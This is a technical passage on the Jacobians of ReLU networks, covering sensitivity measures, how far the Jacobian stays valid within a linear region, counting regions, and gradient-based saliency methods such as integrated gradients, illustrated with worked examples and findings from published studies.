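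Differences between rows are safer. Subtracting one row from another cancels the added function, and the difference doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. It also addresses a specific question, which is why the network favors one class over another. With many classes, the natural comparison is with the runner-up, or one can subtract the average of all the rows from each row. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but they make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, which include a plain gradient at a single input. None of this applies to networks that predict a quantity directly, without a softmax, because the training data determine their actual outputs.

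Row differences have a weakness too. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a fine ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously while hardly changing its value. In a ReLU network, the difference between two logits can have the same kind of ripple, formed by a zigzag across very small linear regions.

### Units and feature scaling

A change of units rescales a sensitivity, as the earlier example of kilometres and metres showed. With several inputs, it can also change which input has the largest sensitivity in magnitude. Suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the data and x₂ has one of 4. Multiplying each column of the Jacobian by the standard deviation of its input expresses the sensitivities per standard deviation. The row (3, −1) becomes (1.5, −4), so x₂ is now the more important input. The Frobenius norm rises from 3.74 to 9.07, although the network computes the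 same function.

Inputs can be ranked by sensitivity only after someone decides what counts as an equal change in each. One standard deviation is a reasonable default when the inputs have unrelated units, because it compares changes that are about equally common in the data. If the goal is to find what a person could do to get a different result, a better unit is the size of change they could realistically make. Yes/no inputs are awkward under any scaling because they can only switch between 0 and 1, and a change that large may well leave the linear region.

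Pixels all have the same unit, but many image pipelines subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by that channel's standard deviation before the network receives the image. The Jacobian then describes sensitivity to the normalized values. Dividing each channel's entries by that channel's standard deviation gives the sensitivity to the original pixels.

The scale of the outputs matters when comparing networks. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every logit row and both norms. The predicted classes stay the same, but the probabilities become more extreme.

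### Sensitivity and generalisation

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) ran a very large experiment to test whether networks that are less sensitive around real data also do better on new data. They wanted to explain why large networks often do better on new data than small ones, even though large networks can represent more complicated functions. They proposed that complexity matters mainly near the data, and asked both how much the output changes when the input moves within its linear region and how likely the input is to move into a different region.

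To measure sensitivity within a region, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the probabilities over the test images. They chose this Jacobian after finding that the logit version predicted test performance less well, as one might expect from the shift argument. To measure changes of region, they slid an image sideways around a closed loop, sampled about a million points along the way, and counted transitions, the points where a hidden unit switched. Neither measure requires the correct labels.

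They trained 335,671 fully connected networks without biases on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, five activation functions and five training algorithms. The main comparisons use only the 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks and 2,097 CIFAR-100 networks that had learned their training images almost perfectly, so that differences in test accuracy couldn't come from a failure to learn those images. A smaller experiment extended the comparison to other image sets. They normalised all images to the same mean and variance, which removes one of the scaling problems above.

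One experiment compared behaviour on and off the data by training a 20-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits 128 times and averaging the results. The input was moved along ellipses, some passing through three training images and others through random parts of the input space where no digits lie. The Jacobian norm stayed uniform along the random ellipses. Along the ellipses through training images, it dropped sharply near each image and was higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. Transitions between linear regions followed the same pattern. A norm measured on random inputs can therefore be a poor guide to how a network behaves on real ones.

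They next compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Four changes each reduced both the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy: using correct labels instead of random ones, adding training images made by shifting and flipping, using ReLUs instead of an activation that levels off, and training on small batches instead of the whole dataset. All but the change in batch size also reduced the number of transitions.

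Across all the networks, a lower Jacobian norm went with a smaller generalisation gap on every dataset. Transition counts showed no general link to the gap, because networks with more units have more transitions regardless of how well they generalise. Novak and colleagues do not prove that low sensitivity causes good generalisation. They also warn against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to favour functions that ignore small changes in the input.

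Among single test images, those with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The softmax explains this pattern. If p is the probability of the correct class, the length of that class's row in the probability Jacobian is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), assuming the logit gradients are of similar size everywhere. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and about 0.01 when p is either 0.99 or 0.01, so a low norm doesn't show whether a confident answer is right or wrong. The same factor enters the averages for whole networks, so part of their link with generalisation may come from the networks' confidence rather than the slopes of their logits.

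### Jacobian norms as predictors since 2018

Researchers now often use geometric complexity, a measure closely related to Novak and colleagues'. It is the average squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian over a dataset. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) derives a bound on generalisation from it, and *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) cites studies since 2018 as support for a strong correlation between geometric complexity and generalisation. But geometric complexity uses logits, so the shift argument applies to it. Adding 5x₂ to both logits of the example network raises the squared norm at (3, 1) from 14 to 74 without changing any prediction.

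The most direct recent test is by Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained many image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested which measure best identifies the one whose accuracy drops least between training images and corrupted or perturbed test images. They scored each choice from 0, for the best model available, to 1, for the worst. Over 26 sets of models, choosing the smallest input-gradient norm scored 0.135 on average, compared with 0.178 for the highest validation accuracy and 0.394 for choosing at random. The gradient norm is therefore informative, but its advantage over validation accuracy is well within the uncertainty. A small drop also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a model that does badly on its training images has less accuracy to lose. When models differed only in learning rate, many of the measures ranked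 pairs at close to chance. The study covers three convolutional architectures, and Nakai and colleagues don't extend its rankings to transformers or larger datasets.

*Position* (2025) argues that generalisation measures are fragile more broadly. Small changes to the learning rate or training algorithm made measures such as weight norms follow quite different curves, while test accuracy barely changed. It therefore seems sensible to compare Jacobian norms only between networks trained in much the same way.

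Region counts also don't reliably indicate accuracy. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted the regions on a flat slice through three handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and an accuracy of 88%. A network trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, had 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 84%. A network trained with MoCo, another such method, had about twice as many regions as the SimCLR network but an accuracy of only 66%.

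*RAT* (2025) flags individual mistakes by measuring how far an input must move before the predicted class changes. Inputs that need only a small move are more likely to be misclassified, and this distance outperformed other common confidence scores on many benchmarks. The distance depends on the gap between the logits, which a Jacobian norm leaves out, as well as on their slopes.

Lower sensitivity isn't always better. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks reach a useful accuracy only if their Jacobian neither vanishes nor explodes with depth at the start of training. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on yes/no inputs, some of them flipped at random, and measured sensitivity by flipping inputs instead of taking derivatives. For most target functions, the best predictor from the noisy inputs is less sensitive than the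 target. The transformers, which tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, learned that predictor instead of the target.

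## How far from the input the Jacobian stays valid

The Jacobian exactly predicts changes in the network's output until the input reaches the border of its linear region. A short formula gives the distance to the nearest border, and in trained image networks that distance is usually tiny. A short distance matters less if the Jacobian is nearly the same on the other side. Judging how far to trust a Jacobian therefore requires measuring both the distance to the border and the change in the Jacobian beyond it.

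### The distance to the nearest border

For each hidden unit, let z be the sum that enters its ReLU, and let g be the gradient of z with respect to the inputs. The unit switches when z reaches zero. A step of length s changes z by at most s·‖g‖, so only a step of length |z|/‖g‖ or more can switch the unit. The radius is the smallest of these ratios over all the hidden units:

r = min |z| / ‖g‖

For the example network at (3, 1), the ratios are:

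| Unit | z | g | Length of g | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | (1, −1) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| h₂ | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| h₃ | −1 | (−1, 2) | 2.236 | 0.447 |

The radius is 0.447, and h₃ sets it. The closest point on the border is (2.8, 1.4), where −x₁ + 2x₂ is 0.

This network has only one hidden layer, so each unit's border is a straight line. A deeper unit's border can bend where it meets the border of an earlier unit, as the first section showed, and g describes only the direction given by the current region's affine formula. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that the formula for r is still exact. If we move in a straight line from the input, every z follows the affine formula that holds at the input until the first unit switches. By that formula, no z can reach zero at a distance less than r, so no unit switches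 and the pattern stays the same throughout the ball. If we move straight towards the border of the unit with the smallest ratio, no other unit switches before we get there, so that unit's z reaches zero at distance r.

The ratios of the other units can give the wrong distance to their borders. In the six-unit network from the first section, take the input x = −0.2, y = 2. The sum entering unit s is 2 and its gradient is (0, 1), which gives a ratio of 2. But the border of s bends at x = 0 and continues along the line y = x, which is 1.56 away. This error doesn't change the radius, because unit p sets it with a ratio of 0.2.

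If a unit's g is all zeros, its z is constant throughout the region, so we can skip that unit. For max pooling, we subtract each of the other numbers in the pool from the largest one and treat each difference as another z. The formula gives the largest ball with a constant activation pattern, but the Jacobian may stay the same beyond it if the neighbouring region has the same W.

Computing g for every hidden unit is the slow part, because backpropagation needs one pass per unit. Lee and colleagues avoid this by using the frozen-network method described earlier to move along each input's direction in turn and record the change at every hidden unit. This takes one forward pass per input, plus one more, and the passes can run in parallel.

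### Other directions and other units of measurement

The radius is how far we can move in the worst direction, and other directions often allow much longer steps. From (3, 1), we can raise x₁ without limit, lower it to 2, or move x₂ anywhere between −1 and 1.5 without switching any unit. When only one input changes, these ranges are more informative than the radius. Lee and colleagues computed such ranges for a network that identifies speakers from recordings, with a separate range for each channel at each moment.

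If every input may move by up to the same amount, the formula uses the sum of the absolute values of g's entries instead of g's length. For h₃ that sum is 3, so both inputs can move by up to 0.333 in any combination.

The radius also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose, as in the previous section, that x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations of 0.5 and 4 across the data. If each input is measured in its own standard deviations, the gradient of h₃'s sum is (−0.5, 8) and the radius is 0.125.

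### Crossing the border

Suppose x₂ rises from 1 to 1.6 while x₁ stays at 3. Unit h₃ switches on at x₂ = 1.5, and the Jacobian changes:

| | At (3, 1) | At (3, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Row for y₁ | (3, −1) | (4, −3) |
| Row for y₂ | (0, 2) | (−1, 4) |
| y₁ predicted by the old model | 6 | 5.4 |
| True y₁ | 6 | 5.2 |

The Jacobian's entries jump at the border, but the prediction error starts at zero and grows gradually because the network's output is continuous. At x₂ = 1.6, only 0.1 past the border, unit h₃ has a value of 0.2. The output y₁ subtracts this value, which accounts for the whole error. A local model can therefore predict well slightly outside its region, even when its coefficients are already wrong.

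The sensitivity of y₂ to x₁ went from 0 to −1. It is 0 at (3, 1) because the effects of x₁ through h₁ and h₂ cancel there. A third effect, through h₃, appears once that unit is on. A zero entry in the Jacobian shows only that small changes to the feature don't affect the output in this region, and the network may still use the feature.

We can also calculate the change in the Jacobian from the unit that switched. Turning on h₃ adds to each row the gradient of h₃, (−1, 2), multiplied by the effect of h₃ on that output. That effect is −1 for y₁ and +1 for y₂, so the rows change by (1, −2) and (−1, 2). In a deeper network, the effect depends on all the layers between the unit and the output. The Jacobian therefore changes little when a unit with a small effect on the output switches.

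### How many regions lie near the data

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that the exponential region counts mentioned in the first section are unusual. One construction makes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units, but adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of the teeth. They proved that for random weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. Roughly, this is because the sum entering a typical unit doesn't oscillate much, so it crosses zero only a few times along the line.

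They then trained networks on handwritten digits. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions fell slightly at first and then recovered, staying close to the number of hidden units throughout training. The average distance to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of hidden units. For a network with three layers of 64 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 grey levels, adjacent levels differ by about 0.004.

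A modest count along a line is compatible with an enormous total, because the inputs have many dimensions. In the digit classifier that Lee and colleagues trained without any special loss, each of the 10,000 test images had a region to itself. (Regions that contain a single case also matter for auditing, which a later section covers.)

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found almost the same thing in a much simpler setting. They drew pairs of random numbers, turned each pair into 256 inputs using fixed cosine functions, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs so that a linear readout could recover the pair. On average, 2,000 held-out points fell in about 1,988 regions. The Jacobian also varied from point to point, with a coefficient of variation (the spread relative to the mean) of 0.66. Yet a linear function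 of the original pair explained about 99% of the variance in the network's output features, so the outputs depended on the pair almost linearly even though there was nearly one region per point. The cosine functions had curved the data, and the network had learned to undo that curvature.

Counts of regions are sensitive to small changes in the weights, so Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure the density of borders near the data instead. They add random noise to the biases, which shifts the borders, and calculate the average amount of border per unit of volume around each data point. For units that can affect the output, this local complexity is approximately

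Σ average of ‖g‖·ρ(z)

where the sum runs over the units and ρ is the bell curve of the noise. A unit contributes most when its z is near zero and its g is long, which are the same conditions that make its ratio in the radius formula small.

When Patel and Montúfar trained a digit classifier on 1,000 images, local complexity (the density of borders between linear regions) and the average length of the output's gradient both dropped late in training. The network also became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. Patel and Montúfar prove that, under certain conditions, a low density of borders limits the average gradient length, but they caution that the relationship is more complicated in other experiments. Their work builds on that of Humayun and colleagues, who found that borders late in training tend to move away from the data and gather around the boundaries between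 classes. If so, Jacobians near the training data may stay valid over larger distances late in training than earlier.

Large regions can also be a sign that training failed. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained networks with three layers of 32 units on random points in a square, with random labels, and counted every region in the square. Before training, the networks had about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, a network trained on 500 points had about 4,200, while one trained on 10,000 points had only 41 and no useful boundary between the classes. The second network's Jacobians stayed valid over wide areas, but the network had learned almost nothing.

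### How much neighbouring Jacobians differ

The Jacobian can change very little from one region to the next, even when the regions are small. For example, suppose the curve x² between 0 and 1 is approximated by 100 straight pieces of equal width. Every point is within 0.005 of an end of its piece, but the slope changes by only 0.02 at each corner. A zigzag with the same 100 pieces could alternate between slopes of 1 and −1, a change of 2 at each corner. The radius is the same for both functions, so it doesn't measure how much the Jacobian changes between regions.

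*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that networks can resemble the zigzag. It examined untrained networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

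Balduzzi and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that a gradient is a sum over all the paths through units that are on. The gradients at two inputs are correlated only through paths that are on for both. They assume that half of the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, so half of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other. Each layer therefore halves the correlation, which is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten.

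Residual connections reduce the problem considerably. In a residual network with batch normalisation, the correlation falls only as 1/√L. If the network also scales down what each layer adds, the correlation falls even less. The theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer network with a scaling factor of 0.1.

This has limited implications for saliency maps because the formula is for typical pairs of inputs, and two nearly identical images would share far more than a quarter of their units. The analysis also covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training.

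Comparing their result with a recent count suggests that the number of regions and the stability of the gradient are largely separate. Wei and colleagues trained small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The network had 21,263 regions with four residual connections and 7,026 without them. So residual connections were associated with more regions in this study and with more similar gradients in the other, although the other study looked at untrained networks.

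Lee and colleagues took a trained 18-layer residual network that classifies photographs into 256 categories, and compared the gradient of the correct class's logit at an image with its gradient at nearby images, in which no pixel value had changed by more than 8/256. They added up the absolute differences over all 268,203 inputs. The median total was 777 for random neighbours and 1,118 for the worst neighbours a search could find. These totals can't be turned into percentages without knowing the size of the gradients, but the shapes in the gradient pictures visibly changed in the paper's examples. Of the 1,024 images they searched, only 42 changed their predicted class at the worst neighbour. The gradient can therefore change a good deal while the prediction stays the same, which also makes it possible to manipulate saliency maps deliberately, as a later section explains.

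These results are hard to generalize. The result for untrained networks is clear but may not carry over to trained ones, and the result for trained networks covers only one architecture and dataset. Anyone relying on a Jacobian should therefore measure how much it changes around the inputs they care about.

### Training for larger regions

Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger regions. The obvious approach is to subtract a multiple of the radius from the training loss, so that training rewards a larger radius. This works poorly because only the nearest unit affects the radius, and because the ratio |z|/‖g‖ is hard to optimise. They replaced it with a smoother loss, called ROLL (for "robust local linearity"):

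loss = usual loss + λ × average over hidden units of [‖g‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)]

The first term in the brackets shortens the gradient, and the second pushes z away from zero until its absolute value reaches 1. Both tend to increase the ratio. The constants λ and C weight these terms relative to the usual loss. An earlier version penalised only the worst unit, but including all units made training more stable. The added terms don't use labels.

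On handwritten digits, the results for a four-layer network were:

| Training | Accuracy | Median radius | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median radius grew about 15 times with no loss of accuracy, and about 50 times with a loss of one percentage point. In the last network, some regions contained images of different digits that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7. The median radii are still small, however. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel of a digit image by one grey level moves it about 0.11, which is well above the largest median radius in the table.

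The full loss is slow to compute because it requires the gradient of every hidden unit. An ordinary training step took 1.3 milliseconds. With ROLL, it took 312 milliseconds using backpropagation and 27 using the frozen-network method. Estimating the gradient lengths from three randomly chosen inputs at a time reduced the step to 3 milliseconds, with comparable accuracy and radii.

The benefit was much smaller on photographs. Computing the radius required too much computation with so many inputs, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison of neighbouring gradients described above. ROLL reduced the median difference by about 6%, for both random and worst-case neighbours, and accuracy was slightly higher. The largest difference fell more, from 5,474 to 3,883. ROLL therefore looks useful for small networks where a guaranteed radius matters, but this experiment gives little reason to expect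 it to stabilise saliency maps in large ones.

### Listing every region

For a network with few inputs, one can list all the regions and their local models. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an algorithm that goes through the layers and tries every combination of on and off units. The number of combinations doubles with each hidden unit. The example network has three units and eight combinations, seven of which occur somewhere in the plane. A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ combinations, so the algorithm checks for impossible ones as it goes and stops pursuing them. Each check solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to determine whether any input satisfies all the inequalities so far.

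AffineLens, the tool by Wei and colleagues, finds the linear regions in a bounded part of the input space that the user specifies, such as a box, without trying combinations that don't occur. It starts from one region, finds which units form its borders, crosses each border into the next region, and continues until it finds no new ones. It then repeats this search inside each region for the next layer. The search doesn't miss any regions because they are all connected through shared borders. The tool also returns a point well inside each region, where one can compute the Jacobian.

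The number of inputs is the main limit on AffineLens. For a single layer of 64 units, trained on random data, it found 742 regions with two inputs, 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and 2,149,855 with five. With four layers of 32 units and four inputs, it found about 2.3 million. In the worst case, the computation grows as the layer width raised to a power that is one more than the number of inputs times the number of layers. For an image with 784 pixels and a network with three layers, that exponent is 2,353. For image classifiers, Wei and colleagues therefore show only two-dimensional views, which vary two of the inputs. They acknowledge that the method may need too much computation for very wide or deep networks or for many inputs.

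Exact counting along a line is much easier, however many inputs there are. Qi and colleagues start with the whole line segment and find where each first-layer unit switches. They split the segment at those points, then repeat the process on each piece for the next layer. Within a piece, each unit's sum is an affine function of the position along the line, so it can cross zero at most once. For three layers of 32 units, this limits the number of pieces to 33³ = 35,937, and the trained networks they tested stayed far below their own limits. A line between two real inputs, such as a loan application and a similar one with a different outcome, shows every change in the Jacobian along the way. (ExactLine, a tool covered in the next section, also works along lines.)

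### Checking a Jacobian before using it

For most networks, the practical approach is to compute the radius and then sample some neighbours:

1. Put the inputs on comparable scales, compute the radius, and note which unit sets it. Report the radius in terms a reader can picture, such as grey levels or standard deviations. If it is too expensive to compute, say so and rely on the samples.
2. Decide how large a change matters for the question at hand. This could be the measurement error in the inputs, or the size of a change that someone could realistically make. The radius is usually a poor guide to this, because it depends on where the borders happen to be.
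3. Sample inputs at that distance and at a few shorter ones, and compute the Jacobian at each. Include some real inputs if there are any close enough, since random steps often lead away from the kind of data the network was trained on.
4. Compare the rows for the output of interest. The angle between two rows shows whether the relative importance of the inputs has changed, and the length of their difference, divided by the length of the original row, shows the overall change. Look separately for entries that changed sign or were zero at the original input.
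5. Compare the local model's prediction with the true output at each sample. This tests whether the change in the Jacobian is large enough to matter at that distance.

In the example, suppose the relevant change is 0.6 in either input. Moving x₁ up or down by 0.6, or x₂ down by 0.6, leaves the Jacobian unchanged. Moving x₂ up by 0.6 changes the row for y₁ from (3, −1) to (4, −3). This triples the magnitude of the sensitivity to x₂, and the difference between the two rows is 71% as long as the original row. Reporting only the angle between the rows would hide this change, because the cosine of the angle is 0.95, which suggests close agreement.

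Random samples can also miss the directions in which the Jacobian changes most. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on photographs, the median difference for the worst neighbours found was about 1.4 times the median for random ones, and a better search might have found larger differences. If someone might choose the inputs to mislead, the check should also search for the neighbour whose Jacobian differs most.

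## From a Jacobian row to a saliency map

The simplest saliency map is a gradient row drawn as an image. Other well-known methods multiply the row by the input, average it with rows from other linear regions, or change the masks that produce it. The row for y₁ in the example network is (3, −1) at (3, 1). Applying each method at this point shows how it changes the row and whether the result is still a derivative of the network.

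### The first gradient explanations

Feature selection can rank features across a whole dataset, but it doesn't explain individual predictions. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining each prediction with the gradient of the predicted class probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether raising the corresponding feature makes the class more or less likely, and its size shows how strongly.

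Their main test was to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. They described 6,512 compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a Gaussian process classifier (a probabilistic model that is not a neural network) on 2,000 of them, and computed the gradient for each of the rest. They then ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures already known to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138 out of 142. The gradients also reflected a known exception that a single ranking for the whole dataset would have missed. Epoxide groups usually make a compound mutagenic, but they don't have this effect in steroids, and the gradient for the epoxide feature was just below zero in almost all steroids that contained one.

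Baehrens and colleagues displayed some of their explanations as images. One classifier separated handwritten 2s from 8s but didn't output probabilities, so they fitted a smooth model to its predictions and differentiated that instead. For some 2s, the image showed which strokes to add and which to remove to turn the digit into an 8.

They also described a case where the gradient fails. Suppose three clusters of points lie side by side, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though the horizontal position decides the class. They suggested using second derivatives, which identify the important direction but not which way to move along it. Second derivatives don't help with the logits of a ReLU network, because they are all zero inside a linear region. One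 has to look at other regions, as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad do.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using the logit instead of the probability. They treated the logit near an image as approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. For a ReLU network, this approximation is exact inside the linear region. They used the resulting map as a starting point for outlining the object in the image, without training a separate model for that task. The plain gradient map is still a common baseline. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, compare against it, but their own methods mask parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

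### What the plain map leaves out

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so each pixel has three entries in the gradient row. The 2013 map takes the absolute value of each entry and keeps the largest of the three:

map at a pixel = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has a gradient row of 150,528 numbers, and the map keeps 50,176 of them, without their signs.

The absolute value hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. On the handwritten digits, it would have removed the distinction between strokes to add and strokes to erase. In the example network, the row (3, −1) becomes (3, 1), which no longer shows that raising x₂ lowers y₁.

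Taking the maximum hides how the channels' effects combine. Suppose one pixel has gradient entries (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and another has (0.6, −0.3, −0.3). Raising all three channels of the first pixel by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.15, but doing the same to the second leaves the logit unchanged because the effects cancel. Yet the map gives the first pixel a score of 0.5 and the second 0.6, so the second looks more important. The map does correctly measure the largest sensitivity to any single channel, but people rarely read it that way.

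These two steps make the picture easier to look at, but they make it impossible to predict the effect of a change from the map. The signed row is therefore worth saving before drawing anything.

### Gradient times input, and the bias

The local linear model for y₁ at (3, 1) is 3x₁ − x₂ − 2. The gradient-times-input method multiplies each sensitivity by the value of its input, which gives contributions of 9 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The bias contributes −2, for a total of 6.

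Contributions depend on where an input's zero is, although, as the first section showed, they don't depend on its unit of measurement. Suppose we replace x₁ by u = x₁ − 3, its difference from an average value of 3. The function becomes 3u − x₂ + 7. At the same point u is 0, so this input's contribution falls from 9 to 0 and the bias rises from −2 to 7. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour from every pixel, so pixels of average colour contribute nothing, however sensitive the output is to them.

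In the experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues classified photographs with VGG16 using only Wx or only the bias b, and b alone did much better. A gradient-times-input map of that network therefore leaves out the term that carries most of the information about the class.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) introduces FullGrad, a method that includes the bias term b. It splits b into one product per bias in the network, as in the earlier check of b. For y₁, all of the −2 comes from the bias of h₂. In a convolutional network, each product belongs to a unit with a position in the image, so the products from one layer can be drawn as a map. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales the maps, enlarges them to the size of the image, and adds them to the gradient-times-input map. Before this processing, the bias products and the gradient-times-input terms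 add up exactly to the output.

The 2019 paper also shows that a saliency map cannot, in general, satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. Completeness means that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. Weak dependence means that the map stays the same throughout a linear region, as W and b do. The two conflict because, with d inputs, the local formula has d slopes and a constant, but the map has only d numbers. The gradient row has weak dependence but omits the constant. FullGrad's list of slopes and bias terms avoids the problem because it is longer than the input, but the single picture made from it is only an approximation.

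Locating the bias doesn't always explain where it came from. In the bent-line example at x = 2, FullGrad attributes the whole output to the output layer's bias, which has no position in the input, and still attributes none of it to x.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution*, explains the difference between the output at the input and the output at a reference point, called the baseline. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each entry by how far that input moved. In a network of ReLUs, the gradient of a logit is constant in each region, so the average is a weighted sum:

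contribution of input i = (change in input i) × Σ (fraction of the path in region r) × (entry i of the row in region r)

On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) in the example network, unit h₁ is always on and h₃ is always off. The sum entering h₂ rises from −2 to 2, so h₂ switches on halfway, at (1.5, 0.5). The row for y₁ is (2, −2) in the first half and (3, −1) in the second, which average to (2.5, −1.5). Multiplying this average by the input changes of 3 and 1 gives contributions of 7.5 and −1.5. They add up to 6, the full change in y₁ from its baseline value of 0.

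No bias term is left over because b doesn't affect the change within a region, and the changes within the regions add up to the total change along the path.

On the bent line, the slope is 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so x gets credit for the whole output. The plain gradient and gradient times input both gave zero in this case.

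The method requires a choice of baseline, and the contributions depend on it. If we start from (2, 0.5), which is in the same region as (3, 1), the row is (3, −1) along the whole path. The contributions are then 3 and −0.5, which explain the rise in y₁ from 3.5 to 6. Both answers are correct, because they explain different changes. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels always get zero because they don't change along the path. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zeros, the average input, a training example and a blurred image among the common choices, and argue that a study should report which one it used. The inputs along the path are also worth checking, because a half-darkened photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, yet its gradients count as much as those near the real image.

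### Finding every region on the path

Software usually approximates integrated gradients by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points. The standard version, called a left sum, includes the baseline but not the input. With four points in the example, it uses the gradients at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the path. At the baseline, h₁ and h₃ receive exactly 0, and most software treats them as off and computes the gradient there as (0, 0). At the halfway point, h₂ also receives exactly 0, which gives (2, −2). The resulting contributions, 5.25 and −1.25, add up to 4 instead of 6. Two points, one in the middle of each region, would have given the exact answer.

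Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, removed the approximation with an algorithm called ExactLine. It finds every point on a line where a unit switches, working through the layers as the line-counting method in the previous section does. One gradient from each piece between these points, weighted by the length of the piece, then gives integrated gradients exactly. For networks with over 60,000 units, ExactLine often takes only seconds.

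"Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks" compares the usual approximation of integrated gradients with the exact values on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a black image as the baseline. A common recommendation is to sample enough points between the baseline and the input for the pixel contributions to add up to roughly the right total. With that many points, the contributions were off by 25%, 24% and 45% on average. Errors in different pixels can cancel, so a correct total doesn't guarantee correct contributions.

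| Network | Gradients for the exact answer | Points for 5% error, left sum | Points for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 points. The trapezoidal rule also includes the input itself and gives each end of the path half weight. It usually needed fewer points than the left sum, though it was less accurate for some images. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the exact method for small networks. For larger ones, they suggest running it on a test set to find how many points are enough.

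Sotoudeh and Thakur also used ExactLine for a purpose other than saliency maps, on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They followed the network's advice as another plane approached along a line. They found a stretch, missed when checking evenly spaced points, where the network advised a strong left turn in the middle of a range where it otherwise advised a weak one.

They also tested an explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that such examples exist because networks are too linear, so many tiny changes that each follow the gradient add up to a large change in the output. Their attack changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the training loss. Taken literally, the explanation implies that an image and its altered copy should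 lie in the same linear region.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they don't. The line between them crossed many regions. For a typical handwritten digit, it crossed 1.36 times as many as a line of the same length in a random direction, and for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, 1.78 times as many. The explanation could still hold if the gradient stayed nearly the same from region to region, but the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

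This rules out the literal version and weakens the looser one. But the attack depends only on the slope in the direction it moves, and gradients can differ a lot in other directions without changing that slope. For saliency maps, the result is another reason not to assume that a gradient row stays accurate after a small change to every pixel.

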